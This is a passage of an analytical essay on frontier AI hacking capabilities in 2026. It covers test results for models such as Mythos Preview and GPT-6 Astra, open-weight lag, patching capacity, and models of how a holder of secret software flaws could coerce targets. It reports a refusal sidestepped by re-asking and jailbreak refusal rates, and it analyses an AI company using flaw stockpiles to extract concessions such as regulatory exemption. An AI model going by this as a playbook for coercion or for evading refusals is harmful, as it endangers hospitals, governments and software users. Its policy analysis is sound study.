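*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined the results of about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released within weeks of it, was about 3 months ahead. The gap between the two was therefore roughly 4 months of normal progress. The uncertainty is large, with 90 percent confidence intervals of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

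Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview had a big lead in finding flaws. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262 percent above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if used as heavily. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI tools to check their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

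This difference affects what a holder could threaten. If Anthropic's lead was mainly in building exploits, fewer others could match its ability to attack than its ability to help defenders find their flaws. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned about the model's ability to build complete attacks from the flaws it found.

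### The British government's tests

AISI tested Mythos Preview independently and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines many, so AISI had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

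Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, because it got stuck in the office systems before reaching the industrial equipment.

AISI confirms that its simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that it did not penalize Mythos Preview for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies once it was inside their networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

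In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested each completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could be luck. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

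Epoch AI explains that some of the first outside tests of Mythos Preview used an early internal version, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one on 7 April. OpenAI had matched the early version, which led some people to conclude that it had already caught up. For a few weeks, anyone relying on those scores would have underestimated Anthropic's lead.

### What cheaper models could reproduce

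The best-known challenge to Anthropic's lead came from Aisle, whose system had found the 12 OpenSSL flaws announced in January. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving small, cheap models the code that contained flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight models he tried detected a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including the smallest, which cost 11 cents per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process). The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder to detect. One small model identified the whole problem, but another classified the code as safe.

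Fort had picked out the relevant code beforehand and explained what it was for, so the models had much less searching to do. He says the tests don't show that these models could find and exploit the flaws on their own. The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes the same objection more strongly, arguing that the models received very detailed context, including hints about what kinds of flaw to look for.

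At a reader's suggestion, Fort showed six models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Only one recognised it as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that calls all code dangerous will always catch the real flaw, so the perfect score on the original code was less impressive than it looked. However, a good checking system could filter out many of the false alarms.

AISLE later addressed the main objection in *System Over Model*, which reports that a simple program using similarly small models detected the FreeBSD flaw while scanning the code without being told where to look. The company has an interest in this result because it sells a security system that can work with many models and argues that the system matters more than the model. But other evidence also suggests that Mythos Preview was not the only model that could find these flaws. The Decoder's *The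 myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test by another company, Vidoc, in which Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

The small models did worse at planning an attack. None of them proposed the method that Mythos Preview used to exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Some suggested alternatives that Fort considered plausible, but he did not test them. His results fit Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in building exploits.

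### OpenAI's Astra models

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

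OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build exploits from 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

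This is OpenAI's judgement of its own model by its own standard, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's claims about Mythos. But OpenAI had a reason not to exaggerate, because the designation required stronger safeguards and contributed to delays. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, though at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

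On 1 December, AISI reported stronger evidence. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new simulated network with better security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months preparing the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra broke in on every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

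The models started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the computers in the fictional company's research department. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI said the models did original security research, including building their own tools, which it had not seen in earlier simulations.

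Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to notice an attack and respond. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows's protections. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer systems first, but a mistake in the network's setup let them reach internal systems directly. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

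AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for other companies' models, so the test can't show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or Google. But in a single generation, OpenAI's models went from always failing the test to always succeeding, so even a short lead can matter a lot. A rival one generation behind may be only a few months late and still be unable to threaten the same well-defended target.

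Whether a holder has a monopoly therefore depends on the target. Several models can already attack a small company with poor security, so one holder's promise not to attack it is worth little. Perhaps only one or two companies have a model that could get into a bank's well-protected network, so somebody else is much less likely to do the same harm. But a bank probably also has a security team, which these tests left out.

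### Models that anyone can download

Companies can limit who uses a model that runs on their own computers, but they lose that control once they release an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, modify and run. AISI estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best of these models trail the best closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

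The estimate comes from matching each open model with the closed models that performed about as well. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well on individual hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has only a few such simulations. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

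If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because its estimate compares open models with closed ones released before the large jumps in April. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the next leading open model, Kimi K3, in July. AISI tested it jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

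Kimi K3 took over a simulated network called The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It completed 17 steps on average, close to Opus 4.6's 16, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Opus 4.6 dates from February, so the lag on this test was about five months. By then, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulation.

Kimi K3 was much further behind at building exploits. In ExploitBench's 41 cases, it never reached the final stage, which is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best closed models reached that stage in 20 cases on average. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found a similar pattern. Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 at sustaining a long attack, but it solved none of Irregular's hardest problems.

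Test scores may understate how useful open models are to attackers. OpenAI tries to block harmful requests to Astra, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. When another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a task, AISI got around the refusal by asking again. A criminal may therefore get more help from a weaker model that cooperates than from a stronger one that refuses. The open models are also cheaper. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

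### Leaks and criminal use

Outsiders can also gain access to a closed model without permission, as at least one group did with Mythos Preview, according to Just Security. Even brief access could be valuable, because the group would still have any exploits it had already built when Anthropic cut it off. If thieves copied the model itself, Anthropic could not cut off their access.

Public access to Astra also gives any user who can get past all of its safeguards some of the capability that OpenAI is trying to restrict. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitoring, which may catch an attacker who gets past the model's own refusals.

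In May, Google reported the first known case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit. One case is little evidence of how common the practice is, since criminals have reason to hide it. But it shows that criminals could do this less than two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

By December, AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). These attacks are weaker evidence that the leading capabilities have spread, because an attacker can use AI without having one of the best models. Kimi K3's one success on The Last Ones suggests that even an open-weight model can sometimes take over a poorly defended network once it is inside.

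### How long exclusive possession has lasted

How long a company has been the only one with a given ability depends on the ability and on who counts as a rival.

| Ability | First shown by | Matched by | Time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | GPT-5.5, another closed model | A few weeks |
| Completing The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | Kimi K3, an open-weight model, July (1 in 10 attempts) | About three months |
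| Best results in building exploits | Mythos Preview, April | GPT-6 Astra, by September at the latest | Less than five months |
| Breaking into Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December | No rival with published results | Unknown |

These periods start when a company or AISI published its results, so they leave out any time the company had the model before outsiders knew. Anthropic's researchers had about a month of findings from Mythos Preview by the time they announced it. OpenAI disclosed its concerns about Astra almost four weeks before release. Both companies chose to reveal what they had, but a company that wanted to keep its lead secret could have waited longer.

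The pace of progress gives a rough idea of how much a longer secret could hide. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, a model kept secret for t months could handle tasks longer than those of the best public model by a factor of

2^(t / 4.7).

After one month the factor is about 1.2, after six months about 2.4, and after a year nearly 6. These figures assume that the company keeps improving the secret model while the best public model stays the same. But rivals would release new models too, so the lead would be smaller unless the company progressed faster than they did. The doubling time is also uncertain, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than the trend predicted and AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

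A new version of a model can be much more capable than the last even if it keeps the same name, as Mythos Preview showed, and AISI notes that big jumps in ability don't always require a new release. An inspector who tested a model in January might therefore know little about the version the company's staff were using in March. Governments may also have secret models, and intelligence agencies do not publish their test scores.

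Secrecy also makes it harder for a holder to know how strong its own position is. A company may believe that only it can break into a certain bank, when a rival has an unannounced model that is just as good. If the company demands a concession in return for leaving the bank alone, it may be unable to keep the bank safe, because the rival could still break in.

Even a short secret lead could give its holder an advantage that outlasts it. Anthropic found thousands of serious software flaws within weeks and began reporting them to the developers. A less scrupulous company could have kept the flaws secret and still had its list after a rival released an equally good model. The rival would probably find some of the same flaws, but the company could not be sure which ones.

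## Whether a threat can be demonstrated without being used up

A company with a secret list of flaws has no leverage over a target that doesn't believe the list exists. It could prove its claim by showing the target one of the flaws, but the target could then fix that flaw. Even a vague warning may reveal too much. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) reports that experienced exploit developers can find a flaw once somebody hints that a particular piece of code contains one.

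Martin Libicki's *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (RAND, 2013) explored how a state could display its hacking capabilities anyway. According to ClearanceJobs (2013), Libicki thought a display would establish that the capability exists, suggest when its owner might use it, and indicate that using it would do serious harm. Revealing a flaw establishes that the capability exists, but it may not show how much harm it could do, because a way into a power company's email doesn't prove that an intruder could stop the turbines.

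### When to use a secret flaw

The owner of a secret flaw can lose it if the target notices its use, or if somebody finds and fixes it while the owner waits. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) represents these risks with two probabilities. *Stealth*, S, is the probability that the flaw will still work next year if the owner uses it now. *Persistence*, P, is that probability if the owner leaves it alone. The *stakes*, s, are what the owner would gain by using the flaw today. The owner knows today's stakes but only the odds of future ones.

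Let V be the average value of owning a working flaw, and let w be the discount on next year's gains (0.9 in their examples). Using the flaw now is worth s + wSV, and waiting is worth wPV. The owner should therefore use it when

s > w(P − S)V.

V depends on how well the owner chooses its moments. Suppose it uses the flaw whenever the stakes reach some threshold, which happens in a fraction u of years and brings an average gain of G. Then

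V = uG / (1 − wP + uw(P − S)),

and the best threshold is the one that makes V largest. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a die sets the stakes each year at 1 to 6, and using the flaw halves its chance of survival. If persistence is only 0.1, the owner should use the flaw whatever the die shows. At 0.9 it should wait for a 3 or higher, and if the flaw is certain to survive unused, for a 4 or higher. Waiting makes even more sense if most years are quiet and a few bring a crisis.

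Axelrod and Iliev had spying and sabotage in mind, but their model also works for a threat if s is the concession the owner expects to win. Showing the flaw to the target is a use with almost no stealth (S). If S is zero and persistence (P) is 0.9, the owner should save its demonstration for a roll of 4 or higher. If P is only 0.2, the owner should demonstrate the flaw at once, because it will probably lose the flaw even if it waits.

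An attack that needs several flaws is less likely to stay usable than any one of those flaws. If four flaws each have an independent 90 percent chance of lasting the year, the chance that all four last is 66 percent. Stuxnet needed several flaws, and Axelrod and Iliev think this put pressure on its makers to use it soon. The makers had also hidden it well enough to escape detection for 17 months, and good concealment is another reason to use a weapon early.

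Axelrod and Iliev's clearest case of coercion involved trade rather than hacking. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97 percent of the world's exports of rare earths, materials used in electronics and cars, stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not make the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China should have saved such durable leverage for something more important.

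More searching lowers persistence, so their model predicts that owners will use flaws sooner and for smaller gains. The 2026 forum post *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* asks whether Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing would have this effect on existing stockpiles. It also gives reasons to doubt it. Mythos may miss the most valuable flaws that people have found, and some uses may be worth the risk of waiting. Owners who expect to get similar AI may also care less about losing their current stock, because they could soon replace it.

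### How long secret flaws lasted before AI

Ablon and Bogart studied rare data on more than 200 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a research group they call BUSBY. They estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before someone else found and publicly disclosed the flaw it used. The median was about five years. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No feature they examined, such as the type of flaw or the operating system, reliably predicted how long an exploit would last.

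In the same study, an owner who regularly threw out flaws that had become public would lose a median of 5.7 percent of the stockpile in a year. The loss over 90 days was less than 1 percent, but about 40 percent of the exploits became public over the full 14 years. An owner could therefore wait months for a reply to a threat with little risk that somebody would make the flaw public in the meantime.

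Other estimates are less favourable to the owner. An executive at Exodus, which has supplied exploits to law enforcement, told Motherboard that exploits lasted closer to one year on average, and three at most (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that at least two independent parties had reported 12.7 percent of the more than 2,600 flaws it examined. The rate was 10.8 percent for the browser Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android phones. In both products, more than 60 percent of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report.

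Ablon and Bogart counted secret flaws that became public, whereas Herr and colleagues counted flaws that several people reported. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that people who object to governments keeping flaws secret worry most about a third question, how often adversaries find the same flaws in secret. It also notes that the RAND dataset is small and may not be typical.

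AI search should shorten the life of secret flaws and make rediscovery more common. Ablon and Bogart suggest, as one explanation for the low overlap, that private exploit developers and public bug hunters use different methods and look for different flaws. If both groups use similar AI models, their searches will have more in common. Old flaws that survived because nobody had the patience to read the code are also more likely to be found when thousands of copies of a model can read it. But the RAND data end in 2016, so they don't show whether the lifespan has fallen from 6.9 years to two years or two months.

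### What it costs to reveal five flaws

An owner that knows of many flaws can reveal some and still have others to use. War on the Rocks' *Swaggering in Cyberspace* describes how a state could privately send another government its demands, along with the details of a flaw in that government's systems. The target can fix the flaw, but it now knows that the sender found something it had missed and may have found more. The article concedes that many problems with coercion by hacking would remain.

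A simple model shows how AI changes the cost. Suppose an owner finds d new flaws a year and loses a fraction of its stock each year at rate λ, because others find the flaws or software updates happen to remove them. If K is the number it holds, K grows at the rate d − λK and settles where gains equal losses, at

K = d / λ.

Ablon and Bogart found that a constant loss rate fitted their data well. An average life of 6.9 years implies a loss rate, λ, of about 0.145 a year. The rest of this example uses invented numbers. A skilled human team that finds 10 flaws a year would eventually hold a steady stockpile of about 69. If it revealed five of them to prove a threat, it would take six months to replace them. An AI that finds 1,000 flaws a year would replace five in under two days.

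Rivals with similar AI raise λ. If four rivals each find any given flaw at a rate of 0.5 a year, and report what they find so that the makers can fix it, λ rises to 2.145 and the average flaw lasts less than six months.

| Owner | New flaws a year (d) | Loss rate (λ) | Stock (d/λ) | Share lost by revealing five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team, no AI rivals | 10 | 0.145 | 69 | 7% |
| AI, no AI rivals | 1,000 | 0.145 | 6,900 | 0.07% |
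| Human team, four AI rivals | 10 | 2.145 | 5 | All of it |
| AI, four AI rivals | 1,000 | 2.145 | 466 | 1% |

Even with four rivals, the AI's owner has far more vulnerabilities to use up in demonstrations than a human team ever had. The human team would have to use up all of its own to prove its threat. AI may therefore shift this kind of leverage from agencies that rely on people to those with the best models.

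The effect of rivals depends on what they do with the flaws they find. If a rival keeps a flaw secret, the first owner can still use it, so λ doesn't rise, although the owner's promise of safety is worth less. λ can jump when a new model comes out and its users scan all the important software at once. An owner might then lose much of its stock of flaws in a week.

A large stock also takes time to build. Some recent leads have lasted roughly three months. In that time, an owner that started from nothing and found 1,000 flaws a year would have about 250, at the lower loss rate. It could still reveal five without shrinking its stock much. However, only a few of the 250 might work against the target it wanted to threaten, and if it revealed those, the rest would be of little use in that dispute.

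Revealing five flaws once also doesn't prove that the owner has others. A human team with 69 could do the same, and so could a bluffer with exactly five. Revealing five every week would be more convincing, because the human team would run out after about 14 weeks, while the AI's owner could continue indefinitely. But the target would then learn about 260 flaws a year, and might reasonably refuse the demand and keep fixing them.

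### Proof without revealing the flaw

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method of convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, used one to prove that someone knows a vulnerability in a program without revealing its details or the input that exploits it. They demonstrated this on old versions of OpenSSL and the video program FFmpeg, using flaws that were already public. They wanted to help security researchers whose private reports a software maker might otherwise ignore, but a coercer could use the same method to back up a threat.

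The method may suit *smart contracts* especially well, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes a proof that would show a contract before an attack and after it, perhaps with its funds drained, while hiding the steps in between. Since the proof follows the same rules as the real blockchain, it would show that the attack could work there too.

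Even with a zero-knowledge proof, the target learns which program has the flaw, and that may be enough for experts, or an AI that can search the whole program overnight, to find it. The target could also move its money or switch the program off. A proof about a program is also weak evidence that the attack would work on a company's network, where a firewall or an alert employee might stop it. Most importantly for a coercer, the proof makes the threat more believable but can't show that every copy of the exploit has been deleted, so it doesn't help the target trust a promise not to attack if it complies.

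### The Shadow Brokers' auction

In August 2016, an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction hacking tools that appeared to come from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. It released some of the tools free as proof and kept the rest in an encrypted file. It also promised to publish more if bids reached a million bitcoins, then worth more than $500 million. The proof was convincing, and Cisco soon confirmed that one tool exploited a previously unknown flaw in its firewalls. But the group received only about two bitcoins in the first weeks. Bidders had to trust anonymous thieves, and those who lost the auction would not get their money back.

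By advertising the tools, the Shadow Brokers also warned the defenders. In January 2017 the group published a list of Windows tools for sale. Microsoft fixed the most important flaws in March, and the group released the tools in April. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had alerted Microsoft after learning of the theft, and that the agency had used one of the tools, EternalBlue, for more than five years. The list may not have prompted the NSA's warning, but it gave the agency good reason to think the flaws would soon be public. Herr and colleagues add that someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak.

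The release still caused harm despite Microsoft's fix. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, mostly ones whose owners had not installed the update. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. The attackers demanded $300 in bitcoin from each victim, rising to $600, but by August they had received only about $140,000. Security researchers had warned victims that the attackers had no reliable way to tell who had paid, so paying might not recover any files.

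The Shadow Brokers won no known concession from the NSA or anyone else, though money may not have been their real aim. Their release did much of its damage to hospitals and businesses that had no say in the auction. A government that cared about those victims might have paid to prevent the release, but it could not have been sure that the group hadn't already sold or copied the tools.

### Ransomware and the second demand

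Ransomware gangs avoid the problem of proof by doing the damage first. A company that can't open its files doesn't need to be convinced that the attack works, and the gang can show that it has the key by decrypting a few files for free. The gang may lose its access to the network, but it no longer needs that access. This fits Axelrod and Iliev's model, in which criminals whose likely gains hardly change from year to year do best by using a method immediately and for as long as it works.

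Convincing a victim that the threat will end if it complies is harder than showing that the threat is real. Many ransomware gangs steal data as well as encrypting it, and demand money not to publish it. A victim can test a decryption key, but it can't check whether the gang has deleted its copies of the data.

In February 2024, criminals working with the ransomware group BlackCat attacked Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims. They got in with a stolen password, and the attack left pharmacies and hospitals across the country unable to process claims. Change's owner, UnitedHealth, paid about $22 million in bitcoin. Its chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told Congress that he had made the decision to pay. The company said it had paid to do all it could to protect patients' data from disclosure.

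BlackCat's operators, who had supplied the ransomware, apparently kept the whole payment and shut down. A partner who had carried out the attack said he had not been paid and still had the data. In April another group, RansomHub, claimed to have the data, published samples and demanded a second payment. UnitedHealth has not announced that it paid again. The attack exposed information about more than 190 million people.

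The attackers had clearly demonstrated their power and won a large payment, but paying did not make UnitedHealth safe. In the compliance condition, q_c (the risk of harm after paying) had stayed high because BlackCat's operators could not or would not control the person who had the data. UnitedHealth may still have been right to pay given what it knew then, since the disruption was severe and refusing might have led to immediate publication.

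Another gang, LockBit, also broke its promises. When British police and their partners took over its systems in February 2024, they found data from victims who had already paid. But ransomware gangs still collect large sums, so victims will sometimes pay for a promise they don't fully trust. A hospital with patients waiting may pay for a decryption key that works today even if it expects the stolen records to leak later. This evidence is less encouraging for an AI company demanding a permanent exemption from regulation, because the government would mostly be getting the kind of promise that ransomware gangs have broken.

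### Volt Typhoon's footholds

In May 2023, Microsoft reported that a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, which it called Volt Typhoon, had entered important American systems, including some on Guam, a Pacific island with major American bases. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Its targets included communications, energy, transport and water companies. Because many of the targets had little value for spying, the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied responsibility.

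The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December. Their remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but the American officials took them as a tacit admission and a warning. If they were right, China was demanding that the United States stay out of a conflict over Taiwan, or at least reduce its support for the island. There is no public evidence that the United States conceded anything.

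China did not have to reveal its footholds to give this warning, because the Americans had found and publicised them a year and a half earlier. China lost some of its access as a result, since the FBI removed the group's malware from hundreds of hijacked routers and the agencies told companies how to look for intruders. But the discovery also demonstrated China's ability more convincingly than a Chinese announcement would have, because the Americans knew what the hackers had reached and could not be certain they had found everything.

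This was deterrence, so a lack of visible concessions doesn't mean it failed. A president who decided against sending ships to Taiwan might never say that the power grid was one of the reasons. But the threat has the usual weakness of deterrence by secret access. American companies may remove the footholds before China needs them, and China might not know until it tries to use them.

Axelrod and Iliev's model explains why a state might keep such access for years without using it. The footholds had proved persistent, but any large attack would quickly expose them, and a war over Taiwan would be a rare event with extremely high stakes. Axelrod and Iliev warned in 2014 that a country shouldn't judge its vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be saving its best methods for a crisis.

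Revealing a few footholds may be riskier than revealing a few flaws, even for the owner of an AI that could plant thousands of them. Footholds planted by the same system may have a lot in common, such as the tools they use or the computers they report to. Investigators who study one can learn how to find the others, so an owner who reveals five could lose many more.

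## How quickly threatened parties can fix their systems

A hospital that can install a fix before a coercer's deadline has no reason to concede, unless the intruder is already in its systems. The time from finding a flaw to installing the fix is called the patch gap. So far, AI has shortened the early part of this gap much more than the late part.

### From discovery to a repaired machine

Somebody first has to confirm that a suspected flaw is real and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then write a fix and put it in a new release, which every owner has to install. SRLabs, a security consultancy, argues that finding flaws does not reduce anyone's risk until the fixes reach the systems people use.

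AI has made finding flaws much faster, and it can often draft the fix too. Anthropic attaches a candidate patch to a report when its tools can produce one, under its policy on *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. But maintainers still have a lot to do. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that he spent almost all his days on security reports, which he couldn't just discard because they were better than ever. For each one he checks the claim, judges how serious it is, writes a patch, works out when the flaw entered the code, writes a public advisory and corresponds with the finder.

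A finished fix may then wait for the next release. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that a fix can sit in curl's public code for perhaps several weeks before users get it, which gives attackers time to study it. Some software makers now release more often. Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly patches, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, have stopped saving up fixes because different researchers kept rediscovering flaws that AI had already found (Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026)).

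Owners have good reason to test an update before they install it everywhere. A Microsoft security update in April could send the Windows servers that manage an organisation's logins into a restart loop, according to Help Net Security. A hospital that installed it on the first night might have locked out its own staff. Owners also have far more to test, since Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Some equipment needs replacing, which requires money as well as a technician. In November, SonicWall urged customers to replace one generation of its firewalls immediately (Help Net Security, *Week in review*, 2026).

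Meanwhile, attackers are getting faster. Google's researchers reported in November that at least one hacking operation can now turn a new patch into a working attack without a human. When attackers began exploiting an OpenSSH flaw that month, the American government gave its agencies three days to fix it. But patching quickly doesn't help until a patch exists. Help Net Security reports that suspected Chinese spies exploited a flaw in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, for more than two months before the software's maker released a patch.

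Faster discovery and coding shorten only part of the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that confirming a flaw and writing the fix take 20 days, and that release, testing and installation take another 40. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the patch gap falls from 60 days to 42, and a coercer who sets a 30-day deadline can still carry out the threat. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, is trying to shorten the second part by letting paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them. Those customers wait less but have to do more of the testing themselves.

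### How much Project Glasswing has repaired

Project Glasswing is the largest public test of whether defenders can use a head start in finding flaws to get software fixed. Its launch partners, besides Anthropic, were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also got access. According to its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Most of the support therefore went towards running the model, and much less went to the people who would have to deal with what it found. The Atlantic Council notes that Anthropic and other technology companies had already put $12.5 million into grants for that work in March.

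The partners mainly search their own software, while Anthropic searches open-source projects that others maintain. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say how many of these they had fixed in total, but it reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update to the announcement).

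The open-source work is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes counts for each stage. On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues said that over 99 percent of the flaws they had found were still unpatched. The table compares figures from May with those on the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated in November. The May figures come from the May update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, in which Coopersmith (2026) relayed figures from the same day to a security mailing list.

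| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates, before any human check | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by security researchers | 1,752 (high and critical only) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (high and critical only) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

A flaw can skip rows in the table. Of the 5,087 reports, outside security firms had checked 1,862. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 to maintainers without that check, so some of those will be false alarms. "Patched" means that the maintainers have released a fix, but nobody has counted how many computers are running it.

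Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a fix rose from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one also rose, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Maintainers fixed roughly 20 to 25 flaws a week throughout, even as reports came in faster. At that pace, clearing the remaining reports would take almost four years if every one described a flaw worth fixing.

In May, Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, some fixed flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to an already overloaded system. By November, the first explanation no longer applied to flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes had gone to those flaws, more than 60 percent of them would still have been unfixed. About 1,100 of those early reports were unvetted, so some needed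 no fix. But overload clearly explains much of the shortfall, since several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down.

According to the May update, companies using a weaker model, Opus 4.7, to check their own code had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and on coordination between strangers. So a large software company threatened with the publication of its flaws could probably repair many of them in weeks. If the threat concerns a library maintained by a few volunteers, the companies and hospitals that depend on it may have to wait longer for a fix.

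### Moving the bottleneck

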